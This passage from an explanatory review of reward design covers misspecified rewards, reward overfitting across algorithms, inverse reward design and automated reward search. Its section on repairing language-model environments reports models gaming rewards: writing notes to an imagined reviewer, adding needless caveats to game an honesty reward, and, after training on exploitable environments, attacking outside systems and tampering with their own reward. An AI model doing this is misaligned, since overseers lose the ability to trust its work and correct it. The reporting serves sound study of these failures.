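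For five of the nine flawed rewards, agents with larger networks earned more of it and less of the true reward. In four of those cases, the true reward dropped abruptly at a certain network size. In one example, where cars had to merge onto a motorway, the true aim was short journeys but the flawed reward measured average speed. Agents with small networks merged by slightly slowing the other cars, while agents with larger networks stopped before the junction and never merged.

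Keeping a car from merging can raise the average speed, and so the reward. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and one is waiting to join them. If merging slows everyone to 25, the average speed is 25. If the waiting car stays where it is, the average is 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6, although that car never arrives. A designer who tested only small networks would have seen normal merging and had no reason to change the reward.

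Longer training could have a similar effect. In the Atari game, one flawed reward and the true reward rose together at first, but then the true reward fell. The same could happen to a designer who tunes a reward on short runs and trains the final agent for longer. The two rewards usually had a strong positive correlation, even where optimizing the flawed one lowered the true one, so agreement on recorded behaviour doesn't show that a reward is safe to optimize.

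The researchers chose the flaws, so the five cases out of nine are not an estimate of how often this happens. In another Atari test, which rewarded surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks did better on the game's own score too. The choice of true reward was also sometimes debatable. In the insulin simulation, the larger network reduced the patient's health risk, but Pan and colleagues counted this as misalignment because the treatment cost more.

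Krakovna and colleagues conclude that correct specification can matter more as algorithms improve, because a better algorithm may find a solution that a weaker one would miss. A designer who changes to a larger network, a better algorithm or a longer run should therefore repeat the checks, even if the reward hasn't changed. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each method they tested did poorly on at least one of five problems, so none could replace measuring the true reward.

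### Repairing environments for language models

The training environment determines much of a language-model agent's reward. It includes the task, the files the agent can see and the program that checks its work. Developers have recently reported making extensive repairs to these environments after models earned rewards without doing the tasks.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model that February, after the model began writing notes to an imagined reviewer and gaming a reward for honesty by adding unnecessary caveats. Anthropic went back to an earlier saved version and changed the environments before continuing. By spring, its teams were producing environments faster than its reviewers could check them, so in April it stopped all changes for about a month. It flagged over 10%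 of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

To study what happens without such protections, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments with known exploits. In simulations, this model attacked systems outside its assigned task and tampered with its own reward. It misbehaved less before this training. The comparison is good evidence that exploitable environments can cause serious harm, but it doesn't measure how much the repairs improved Anthropic's released models. In a separate assessment, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models and suggested updated training environments as a possible reason.

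Other developers look for exploits before training begins. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model, describes an agent used only to find ways to cheat in the environments. It found many that the developers had never seen in training. Each round of repairs exposed more weaknesses, and the developers continued until the agent found no successful exploit in any environment. They also checked attempts during training and gave zero reward to any they confirmed as cheating.

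This kind of search goes further than patching observed failures. For *IQuest-Q1* (2026), another model, the developers wrote rules to block cheating methods they had already observed. Such rules are necessary, but they may not stop new methods. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which three leading models tried to cheat on 1,860 tasks and succeeded on 409, or 22%. Some tasks had several independent exploits, so blocking one left the others open.

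Developers also have to fix rewards that are too strict. The MiMo developers had an agent attempt each coding task four times, and a second agent judged the solutions independently. If the reward accepted a solution that the judge considered wrong, the tests might be incomplete, and if it rejected one that the judge considered right, they might require something the task never mentioned. Some of the 305 fixes described in *Avalon-M1* also concerned broken tasks, including 982 tasks that lacked a program they needed. A developer who looks only for cheating would miss faults like these, and the model would lose reward for correct work.

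### Which revisions are legitimate

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for a separate shaping reward but not for the task reward. They let the designer change the task reward only if watching the agent has changed the designer's understanding of what the task requires, and only to match that new understanding.

For the parcel robot, the distinction might look like this:

| What the designer sees | Change | Verdict |
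|---|---|---|
| The robot parks in front of a fire exit | Add a penalty for blocking exits to the task reward | Legitimate, because the reward left out something people care about |
| The robot drives back and forth before delivering | Lower the weight of the shaping reward | Legitimate, because the task stays the same |
| The robot stays in the depot | Cut the collision penalty in the task reward from 20,000 to 200 | Not legitimate, because the owner's view of collisions hasn't changed |
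| The robot stays in the depot | Refund part of the penalty through the shaping reward, then phase the refund out | Legitimate, because the full penalty still decides which policy is best |

One useful test is to imagine that a person driving the robot by remote control had behaved the same way. The designer would still want to penalize blocking a fire exit. They would have no reason to reduce the penalty for collisions, because they considered that change only when the algorithm had trouble learning.

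The answer is less clear if the owner sees how rarely the robot delivers and decides that a somewhat higher collision risk is acceptable after all. That is a real change of mind about the task, but it is also convenient for the designer. The owner should make the decision, preferably by answering the original questions about risk again without being told which answer would make training easier. After any change to the task reward, the designer should recalculate the returns of earlier policies, because scores under the old and new versions aren't comparable.

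### Treating the written reward as evidence

All of these revisions come after someone has noticed a problem. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way for the agent to allow for mistakes nobody has noticed yet. The agent treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, given the environment the designer had in mind.

In one example, a robot must reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. The designer writes a reward for a training map with only dirt, grass and the target. Later the robot meets lava, which the reward doesn't penalize, and a robot that follows the reward literally drives straight through it. The training map had no lava, so a reward with a large penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on that map. The designer's choice of reward therefore gives no information about whether lava is good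 or bad.

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. If w̃ is the list of weights the designer wrote and w a possible list of true weights, then

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi})}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

φ̃ lists how much of each feature, such as steps on grass, the robot would encounter on the training map if it followed the written reward. wᵀφ̃ is the value of that behaviour if w is correct, and β is how good the designer is at writing rewards. P(w) is the robot's initial belief about the weights. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written, so w becomes more probable only if the written reward does well under w compared with the alternatives.

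Lava never appears on the training map, so the written reward doesn't change the robot's belief about lava's weight. Suppose that weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. A five-step route crosses one cell of lava, while a nine-step route avoids it.

| Route | Lava is −10 | Lava is 0 | Lava is 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −10.5 | −0.5 | 9.5 | −0.5 | −10.5 |
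| Around it | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

A robot that maximizes average reward still crosses the lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which goes around. In their simulations, this robot entered lava much less often than one that followed the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and saw only unfamiliar sensor readings. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sometimes mistook lava for the target.

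The study by Booth and colleagues supports the idea that a written reward is reliable mainly in the situations its designer considered. Of the 30 submitted rewards, 25 led to the right optimal policy when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

The robot's caution would also make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it could ask the designer about unfamiliar things instead. Calculating Z(w) exactly takes a lot of computation, because it requires working out how the robot would behave under every reward the designer could have written. They approximated it on small grids. They also assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that designers make random mistakes, although people who judge one state at a time make the same mistake repeatedly.

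Inverse reward design also helps little when the written reward already produces bad behaviour in the training environment. The method assumes that behaviour is approximately what the designer wanted, so someone still has to watch the agent and correct the reward.

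## Testing whether a reward works only with one algorithm

A designer who revises a reward usually trains every version with the same algorithm and settings, so the final version may work well only with them. Booth and colleagues call this *reward overfitting*, by analogy with a model that fits its training data closely but predicts new data badly. This is a problem when someone reuses the reward with another algorithm or uses it to compare algorithms.

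### The definition

A *learning context* consists of a learning algorithm, its hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and an environment. Let D₁ be the contexts the designer has tried and D the wider range in which the reward might be used. M(τ) is the task metric for a run τ, and π with the subscript r, D is the policy that results from training on reward r in contexts from D. A reward r₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is another reward r₂ for which

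$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_1, D_1}}[M(\tau)] > \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_2, D_1}}[M(\tau)]$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_1, D}}[M(\tau)] < \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_2, D}}[M(\tau)]$$

In words, r₁ gives better results than r₂ in the contexts the designer tried, but worse results on average across the wider range.

Whether a reward is overfit therefore depends on the choice of D. A team that will only train one robot with PPO has no reason to care how the reward works with other algorithms. The definition also sets no minimum gap, so almost any tuned reward will count as slightly overfit to something, and the size of the gap matters more than whether the reward meets the definition.

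### 5,196 rewards with different settings

Booth and colleagues tested for overfitting in the Hungry-Thirsty gridworld, where the agent should eat as often as possible but can't eat while thirsty. They used 200-step episodes and wrote each reward as four numbers, [a, b, c, d]:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

The plain task reward is [0, 0, 1, 1], which gives 1 for each step the agent isn't hungry. The researchers formed rewards by choosing each of the four numbers from nine values between −1 and 1, then excluded those that obviously favour drinking forever, which left 5,196. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward for 2,000 episodes, then repeated this with other discount factors and another learning rate. The score was the number of steps without hunger throughout training, so it measures both how fast an agent learns and how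 good it becomes.

They then used Kendall's τ to compare how the rewards ranked in different contexts. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient uses the same formula, which gives 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Rewards | Contexts compared | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 5,196 | γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,196 | Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
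| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |
| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.07 means that two contexts rank about 53.5% of reward pairs in the same order, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

Part of the difference in results between discount factors comes from a change in the optimal policy rather than from learning. With [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5], agents avoided hunger on about 25% of steps at γ = 0.99 but only 2% at γ = 0.5. Under this reward, a hungry agent receives −0.05 per step if it is thirsty and −0.1 if it is not. At γ = 0.5, an agent that never drinks has a return of −0.05/(1 − 0.5) = −0.1. If the food is five steps from the water, drinking and then walking to eat returns roughly −0.18, because the agent discounts the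 meal heavily. In that case the optimal policy is never to drink, so an agent that learned perfectly would still score zero on the task.

The learning rate can't change which policy is best, so comparing learning rates gives cleaner evidence of overfitting. With the reward [−0.5, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], agents avoided hunger on about 19% of steps at a learning rate of 0.05 and 7% at 0.25, averaged over 1,000 runs at each rate.

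Luck also lowers these correlations. If it accounted for half of the variance in normally distributed scores, τ would be only about 0.33 even if each reward were as good in one context as in the other. Luck would have to account for far more than half to explain a τ of 0.11 by itself. Ranking the same rewards twice in one context would show how much disagreement comes from luck.

### The plain reward did well

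The best reward differed between every pair of settings in the original search. But when 5,196 rewards get ten runs each, some will score highest by chance, so Booth and colleagues ran the top rewards 1,000 more times. The best reward for γ = 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is the plain task reward multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05 per step. Because every episode has the same length, it ranks policies exactly as the plain reward does.

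The table compares this reward with the original winner in each of the other settings. The percentages are the share of steps without hunger, calculated from the midpoints of the published bounds.

| Setting | [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | Original winner in that setting |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.8 | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| γ = 0.5 | 25.2% | 24.7% |
| Learning rate 0.25 | 13.4% | 19.2% |

A version of the plain reward therefore did at least as well as the winning reward at each of the three discount factors. It lost clearly only at the higher learning rate. The winning reward there, [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05], gives 20 times as much for being fed and thirsty as for being fed and not thirsty, which nobody would write to describe the task.

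### 107 rewards with four algorithms

Booth and colleagues compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that people wrote during the expert study described below. All of the rewards led to the right optimal policy in easy layouts. The algorithms were Q-learning, DDQN (a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network), and PPO and A2C, which both improve a policy directly using value estimates. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, or a million steps, and the scores are averages over ten runs.

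The most striking case was the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], which scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. The A2C agents almost never ate. They may have settled at the water, where drinking without eating gives a reward of about 0.17 per step.

The researchers chose this case because the gap between DDQN and A2C was so large. When they ran it 30 more times, the gap shrank, with DDQN averaging about 139,000 and A2C about 15,000. The original DDQN score was well above the upper bound of 182,944 from the new runs, so luck contributed a lot to it. The gap is still large and statistically significant.

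Of all 107 rewards, including the shaped ones people had tried, the plain task reward, [0, 0, 1, 1], was the best for both PPO and A2C. These two algorithms also had the highest correlation in the table, perhaps because they work in similar ways. With 107 rewards, chance can easily move τ by about 0.13 in either direction, so the other values rule out strong agreement but can't distinguish weak agreement from none.

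### The expert study

The 107 rewards came from the 30 participants in the previous section's study. Each participant chose an algorithm and hyperparameters as well as a reward. Nearly all of them added shaping that they didn't need, and 53% submitted rewards that failed in the hardest layout, with food and water in opposite corners.

To measure overfitting, Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward a participant had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C with fixed settings. They counted a participant as having overfit if any rejected reward beat the final one by at least 20,000 with at least one algorithm. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layout, 15 (68%) had overfit.

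For example, participant P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. Divided by 100, the submitted reward is [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], quite close to the rejected one. Much of the difference in score may come from the rewards' scale, which doesn't affect the optimal policy but can disrupt a neural network's value estimates. Automatically rescaling rewards before training might remove that part of the problem.

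The 68% figure probably overestimates overfitting as formally defined. The test left out the algorithm and settings that the participant had used, so it couldn't show whether the final reward was better in that context. A participant who simply picked a bad reward would count as having overfit. Each rejected reward also had three chances to win, one with each algorithm. The threshold for winning was only 20,000, or four steps per episode. By comparison, the average for the striking DDQN case fell by about 93,000 when the researchers repeated it. In a stricter version, where a rejected reward had to win by 20,000 on the average of all three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfit.

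The participants also had little reason to avoid overfitting. The researchers offered a $10 bonus to the ten people whose combination of reward, algorithm and settings performed best, so a participant could win with a reward that worked only with the algorithm they chose.

### Why participant P25's agent keeps drinking

A reward can also fail with every algorithm because it makes the wrong behaviour optimal. Participant P25 wrote the reward from the previous section, [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], which makes drinking forever the best policy. P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger, and being both hungry and thirsty was worst.

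Staying at the water earns about 0.17 per step. Now suppose the agent goes to eat in the hardest layout of the four-by-four grid, where the food is nine steps away. It has a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of arriving before it gets thirsty. A successful trip looks like this on average:

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, not thirsty | 9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Eat until thirst returns | 10 | 9 × 1 − 0.35 = 8.65 |
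| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | 9 × −1 = −9 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 29 | 2.65 |

That is 0.09 per step, so even a successful trip yields only about half as much reward per step as staying at the water. If the agent turns back whenever it gets thirsty on the way, the average over all trips is about −0.08 per step. When the food is only three steps away, the same calculation gives about 0.32 per step, which is better than staying at the water, so a designer who tested only that layout would not notice the problem.

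Replacing the 0.3 with 0 wouldn't repair the reward, because staying at the water would still earn more per step (about −0.1) than going to eat (about −0.2). The fault is that a hungry agent's reward depends too much on whether it is also thirsty. The difference is 1.3 in P25's reward and was 0.04 in the best reward that Singh and colleagues found.

### Evidence from larger tasks

The evidence from Booth and colleagues has clear limits. They used one small domain and a family of rewards that couldn't depend on location, and for most rewards they averaged results over only ten runs. Their experts were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, five master's students and seven undergraduates, and people could qualify just by having passed a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth. Nobody seems to have directly replicated the study in another domain, but several later projects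 found related effects.

The closest match is *FastTD3* (2025). Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk with PPO and with their own algorithm, FastTD3, which learns from stored experience. They began with a reward that earlier developers had probably tuned for PPO, then tuned a version for FastTD3 by strengthening the penalties.

| Algorithm | Reward tuned for PPO | Reward tuned for FastTD3 |
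|---|---|---|
| PPO | Natural walk | Walks too slowly |
| FastTD3 | Abrupt arm movements | Smooth walk |

Each algorithm produced a usable walk only with its own reward. Seo and colleagues judged the walks by eye and reported no separate task metric, so the table doesn't show how large the differences were.

Similar algorithms may share good rewards more often. *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search*, a 2026 paper, tested methods that choose how to modify a candidate solution to problems such as planning delivery routes. On two of these problems, one reward worked at least as well as the other for both bandit algorithms, but neither reward was consistently better for the deep learning methods. DDQN was also more sensitive than PPO to the choice of reward. The researchers attribute this to DDQN picking the action with the highest estimated value, so that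 any distortion in those estimates directly affects its behaviour, whereas PPO uses value estimates only to help train a separate policy.

How fast a language model learns from a reward depends in large part on its starting policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that learning is slow when a reward gives similar scores to the answers a model is likely to produce. Suppose three possible answers have rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1. The reward variance is 0.25 for a model that gives only the first and last answers, equally often, and 0.0025 for a model that gives only the last two, equally often. The minimum training time in their theorem scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so it is about 4.6 times as long for the second model, other things being equal.

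One model can therefore learn quickly and another slowly from the same reward, even if the reward ranks every answer correctly. Razin and colleagues prove this difference between models only for a simplified kind of policy, but their experiments with language models of up to eight billion parameters support the theory.

### Ablations and comparisons between algorithms

In an *ablation*, researchers remove one component of an algorithm to find out how much it contributes. Booth and colleagues point out that this can mislead if someone tuned the reward with the component in place. Suppose the success rates are:

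| | Reward tuned with the component | Reward tuned without it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm with the component | 80% | 74% |
| Algorithm without it | 60% | 78% |

A paper that reported only the first column would credit the component with a gain of 20 percentage points. When each version has its own reward, the difference is only 2 points. The component may still be useful, but most of its apparent benefit came from tuning.

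Comparisons between algorithms have the same problem, since a new method is often tested on a reward tuned for an older one. In Meta-World, changing the reward was enough to change which algorithm performed best. McLean and colleagues suggest that the algorithm MAML was insensitive to the change because it refits its value estimates to each batch of data, which keeps its training signal at a reasonable size.

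Researchers can make a comparison fairer by tuning the reward separately for each algorithm with the same budget, then judging every policy by the task metric. If all the algorithms can learn from the plain task reward, using it avoids this tuning. The task reward may still favour the algorithm that explores best, but exploration ability is a real difference between algorithms. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the problem and once as a hyperparameter of the algorithm, and Knox recommends the same separation.

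### Testing on held-out contexts

A designer can test a reward for overfitting as machine learning researchers test a model, by keeping some cases out of the tuning process. Muslimani and colleagues did something close to this to find out which rewards from the expert study were better. They trained three algorithms on each reward, with six learning rates, three exploration rates and ten random seeds, or 540 agents per reward, and averaged the task metric. All three algorithms were close relatives of Q-learning, so the test gives little evidence about methods such as PPO. The Lunar Lander study in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* trained agents only with SAC, so some of the rewards that failed there might work with another algorithm.

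A fuller procedure would be:

1. List the algorithms, hyperparameters and layouts with which the reward might realistically be used. Leave out any that nobody will need.
2. Set some of each aside before tuning begins. Changing only the random seed doesn't create a new context.
3. Tune the reward in the remaining contexts and keep a shortlist of perhaps three to five candidates. Always include the plain task reward.
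4. Check that each candidate favours the right behaviour in every layout. In a small grid, a program can calculate the optimal policy. In a larger task, the designer can compare the returns of a few hand-written policies, including one that does nothing useful.
5. Train every candidate in the same held-out contexts, with the same budget and several new seeds.
6. Rank the candidates by task metric within each context, then look at the average and the worst result. Never rank them by training return, because each candidate measures it differently.
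7. If the results lead to another revision, set aside new contexts for the next test.

For the parcel robot, the mean task returns might be:

| Reward | Context used for tuning | New algorithm | New learning rate | New building | Held-out average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain task reward | 20 | 22 | 18 | 19 | 19.7 |
| Shaped reward A | 38 | −5 | 12 | 30 | 12.3 |
| Shaped reward B | 33 | 29 | 27 | 28 | 28.0 |

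Reward A performs better than B in the context used for tuning, but it is overfit to that context. If the team expects to change algorithms, it should choose B. If it will keep the same algorithm and settings and only add buildings, A is still the better choice, 30 to 28, provided the difference is larger than the noise.

A poor result with a new algorithm may also mean that the algorithm can't learn the task under any reward. The designer can check whether the algorithm succeeds with at least one candidate reward, and drop that algorithm from the test if none works.

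The main drawback is the number of training runs. Five candidates, two algorithms, two learning rates, three layouts and five seeds require 300. In the gridworld, a run took three to nine minutes on one computer, so 300 runs would take at most about two days. For a robot that needs a day of simulation per run, the designer could instead draw ten contexts at random from the held-out set and train each candidate once in each, for 50 runs. Using the same ten contexts for every candidate matters because otherwise one reward might win only by being tested in easier contexts.

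## Searching for rewards automatically

In the outer loop described so far, a person watches each trained agent and decides what to change. A program can take over this work if it has a way to score a trained policy. The designer writes a reward with adjustable parameters *w*, such as the weights of its terms, and the program repeats four steps:

1. Choose values for *w*.
2. Train an agent on the resulting reward r_w.
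3. Run the trained policy and score it by the task metric F.
4. Use the scores so far to choose the next values.

The agent trains only on r_w, and the program uses F only to compare the results. This is the optimal reward problem of Singh and colleagues, who solved it by trying every candidate reward. Later methods are designed to find a good reward with fewer training runs.

### Evolutionary and black-box search

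An evolutionary search keeps a set of candidates, drops the worst and makes new ones by altering or combining the best. *Genetic programming* applies this to small programs instead of lists of numbers. A candidate reward might be "if thirsty, −0.05, otherwise −0.01". A mutation could change one of the numbers or test for hunger instead of thirst, and a crossover could insert a piece of another candidate. Niekum, Barto and Spector searched for rewards this way in 2010. The designer doesn't have to choose the terms in advance, but such a flexible search needs many evaluations, as *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* notes.

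Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, fixed the terms and searched only for their weights. They wanted a robot with a laser rangefinder to drive to a nearby goal in an office building. The outer objective was simply whether the robot reached the goal before the episode ended. These are the weights that the search found:

| Term, at each step | Weight |
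|---|---|
| 1, always | −0.446 |
| Minus the distance to the goal | 0.333 |
| 1 for a collision | −0.120 |
| Minus the turning speed | 0.153 |
| Distance to the nearest obstacle | 0.671 |
| 1 for reaching the goal | 16.081 |

These weights make sense only as help for the learning algorithm. Nobody describing the task would make the penalty for a collision about a quarter of the penalty for one ordinary step. The robot has other reasons to avoid obstacles, since it earns 0.671 more at every step by staying a metre further away, and it never collects the reward of 16 if it gets stuck against a wall.

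The search trained 1,000 agents, 100 at a time, for five million steps each. The first 100 had random reward weights, and an optimization program used their results to propose weights for the rest. The search took 12 days and about 32 years of simulated driving. Another search then tuned the sizes of the neural networks, scoring them by the new reward instead of by arrivals.

In the training building, the resulting policy scored 0.90 on the outer objective, compared with 0.54 for a policy with a hand-tuned reward and network. In three new buildings the gap almost disappeared, with success rates of 89% for the automated policy and 86.5% for the hand-tuned one. The hand-tuned policy took longer routes because it kept switching between forward and reverse. Chiang and colleagues allowed more time per episode in the new buildings, which may explain why the hand-tuned policy nearly caught up. On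 a second task, following a long path, the automated policy had a larger lead, 98.7% to 88.3%.

Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same method to four simulated robots, including Ant and Humanoid. They kept the standard reward terms, used up to 1,000 agents to search for new weights, and scored each policy by the distance it travelled or, for a humanoid learning to stand up, the height it reached. For comparison, they used the same optimization service to tune the algorithm's hyperparameters with the reward unchanged.

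With the SAC algorithm, tuning the reward worked better on all four tasks, and the Humanoid score was 489% higher. With PPO, it worked better on only two. The best weights also depended on the algorithm. For Humanoid, the weight on contact forces was 0.37 times the weight on speed with SAC, but 4.3 times with PPO. Many sets of weights may work about equally well, so some of this difference could be due to chance.

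### Evolving rewards during training in Capture the Flag

These searches train every agent fully before using its score. *Population-based training* changes the rewards while the agents are still learning. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) used it for Capture the Flag, a mode of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and players can tag opponents to send them back to the opponents' base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

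Each agent makes 4,500 decisions per game. When the only reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, agents learned nothing. The researchers therefore gave each agent its own weights for 13 game events, such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent. Winning remained the outer objective. The method works as follows:

1. Start 30 agents with random weights. The designers fix only the sign of each one, so that capturing a flag is always good and being tagged is always bad.
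2. Let the agents play with and against each other, mostly in evenly matched games. Each agent learns from its own weighted events.
3. Use the results to keep a skill rating for every agent, as in chess.
4. From time to time, compare an agent with another from the population. If it is weak enough by comparison, replace its policy, weights and hyperparameters with copies of the stronger agent's.
5. Change each copied value by 20%, up or down, with a probability of 5%.
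6. Let the new agent play at least 1,000 games before changing it again.

The ratings convert into a chance of winning. If ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the ratings of two agents, a team of two copies of the first beats a team of two copies of the second with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(\psi_1 - \psi_2)/200}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 76% of games.

The reward weights changed as the agents improved. Early in training, picking up the opponents' flag earned a large reward. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. Agents also spent more time defending their base towards the end. A designer who wrote one fixed reward would have had to choose between helping agents early in training and helping them later.

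After about 450,000 games each, the agents won more often than strong human players. Other innovations also contributed, including a new network design, so this result doesn't show how much the evolved rewards helped. A comparison between two versions of the agent comes closer to isolating their effect. Both had the same network and population-based training, but one used the game's default points (6 for a capture, 1 for a pick-up and so on) while the other evolved its reward weights. In a test without opponents, pairs of agents with evolved weights scored 23 flags per match, compared with 14 for pairs with the default points.

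Jaderberg and colleagues list the method's greediness as one of its limitations. It may replace an agent that improves slowly, along with its reward, before the agent becomes strong.

### Learning the reward by gradient

Both methods treat training as a black box that takes in weights and returns a score. If the program can differentiate through the learning update, it can calculate which change to the reward would help. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) adds a learned *intrinsic* reward r_η(s, a) to the task reward. A neural network with parameters η computes the intrinsic reward, and another network with parameters θ is the policy. The program alternates between two updates.

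It first improves the policy on the sum of both rewards, where λ is the weight of the intrinsic one and α is a step size:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\, J^{\,\text{task} + \lambda\,\text{intrinsic}}(\theta)$$

It then improves the intrinsic reward, but judges it by the task return alone:

$$\eta' = \eta + \beta\;\nabla_{\theta'} J^{\,\text{task}}(\theta')\;\nabla_\eta\, \theta'$$

The product comes from the chain rule. Its first factor is how the task return would change with the policy's new parameters. The second is how those parameters would have changed if the intrinsic reward had been different. For an action a_t in state s_t, the second factor is

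$$\nabla_\eta\, \theta' = \alpha\lambda \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, \nabla_\eta\, r_\eta(s_i, a_i)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Suppose there is one state with two actions, A and B, whose task rewards are 1 and 0. The policy has one parameter, θ, and starts by choosing each action half the time. The intrinsic reward for A is η, which starts at 0. Let α be 0.1 and λ be 1. The agent tries A. A small increase in θ raises the log-probability of A by half as much, so the policy update adds 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to θ. If η had been higher by 1, the update would have added another 0.05. From this one attempt, the program estimates that the task return rises by about 0.5 per unit of θ. The gradient for η is therefore 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, which is positive, so the program raises the intrinsic reward for A.

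Properly measuring the new policy's effect would take a second episode. To save data, Zheng and colleagues reuse the first episode and correct for how much more or less likely the new policy is than the old one to take the same actions.

If the agent tries B instead, the task return is 0 and so is the gradient. The gradient is also 0 in any task where no episode earns task reward. The method measures a reward's effect after only one update, so it misses benefits that appear after many updates.

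The researchers tested the method on 15 Atari games, where it beat the same algorithm without intrinsic rewards on all 15 and by more than 10% on nine. That comparison favours the method, because they tried up to 24 settings per game and reported the best, while the baseline kept its default settings. They also tested five simulated robots whose rewards arrived only every 20 steps, this time without tuning for each task. Intrinsic rewards improved performance on four robots and reduced it on Ant. On three of the five, agents trained on the intrinsic reward alone did about as well as those trained on both rewards, so the network had learned much of the information in the task reward.

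### Tuning rewards and hyperparameters together

Researchers usually search over rewards and hyperparameters separately, holding one fixed while they vary the other. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) tested whether the best choice of one depends on the other. For Lunar Lander, they paired one hyperparameter with one reward weight at a time, tried every combination of 100 values of each, and trained ten PPO agents per combination, or 100,000 agents per pair.

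The best weight for distance to the landing pad changed a lot with the hyperparameters, the one for speed changed less, and the one for tilting stayed near zero. So a designer can't always tune the reward weights and the hyperparameters separately.

They then compared tuning each part separately with tuning both at once. The score is landing time in Lunar Lander, distance in Ant and Humanoid, and dirt removed by a robot arm in Wipe (maximum 142).

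| Task and algorithm | Default | Reward weights tuned | Hyperparameters tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, PPO (lower is better) | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 |
| Lunar Lander, SAC (lower is better) | 208 | 175 | 194 | 177 |
| Ant, PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Wipe, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |

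Joint tuning helped most on Humanoid. On the easier tasks, it mostly matched the better of the two separate searches, but a designer wouldn't have known in advance which that was. Faust and colleagues had suggested that tuning rewards might be the better use of a limited budget, but this table doesn't support that as a general rule.

The joint search had more values to choose than the separate searches but the same budget, equivalent to 80 full training runs for SAC and 133 for PPO. To stay within that budget, it gave most candidates only a fraction of a full run and continued training the promising ones. For SAC, it usually matched the best separate search after using about a third of the budget.

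A careful search for the reward weights added surprisingly little. When the program drew these weights at random and tuned only the hyperparameters systematically, it still scored 5,913 on Humanoid with SAC and 134 on Wipe. Most of the benefit seems to have come from trying varied weights.

Dierkes and colleagues also tried subtracting the score's standard deviation from its average, so that the search would prefer consistent policies. For Humanoid with SAC, this cut the variation between episodes from 12% of the average to 1%, without lowering the average.

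### Language models that write rewards

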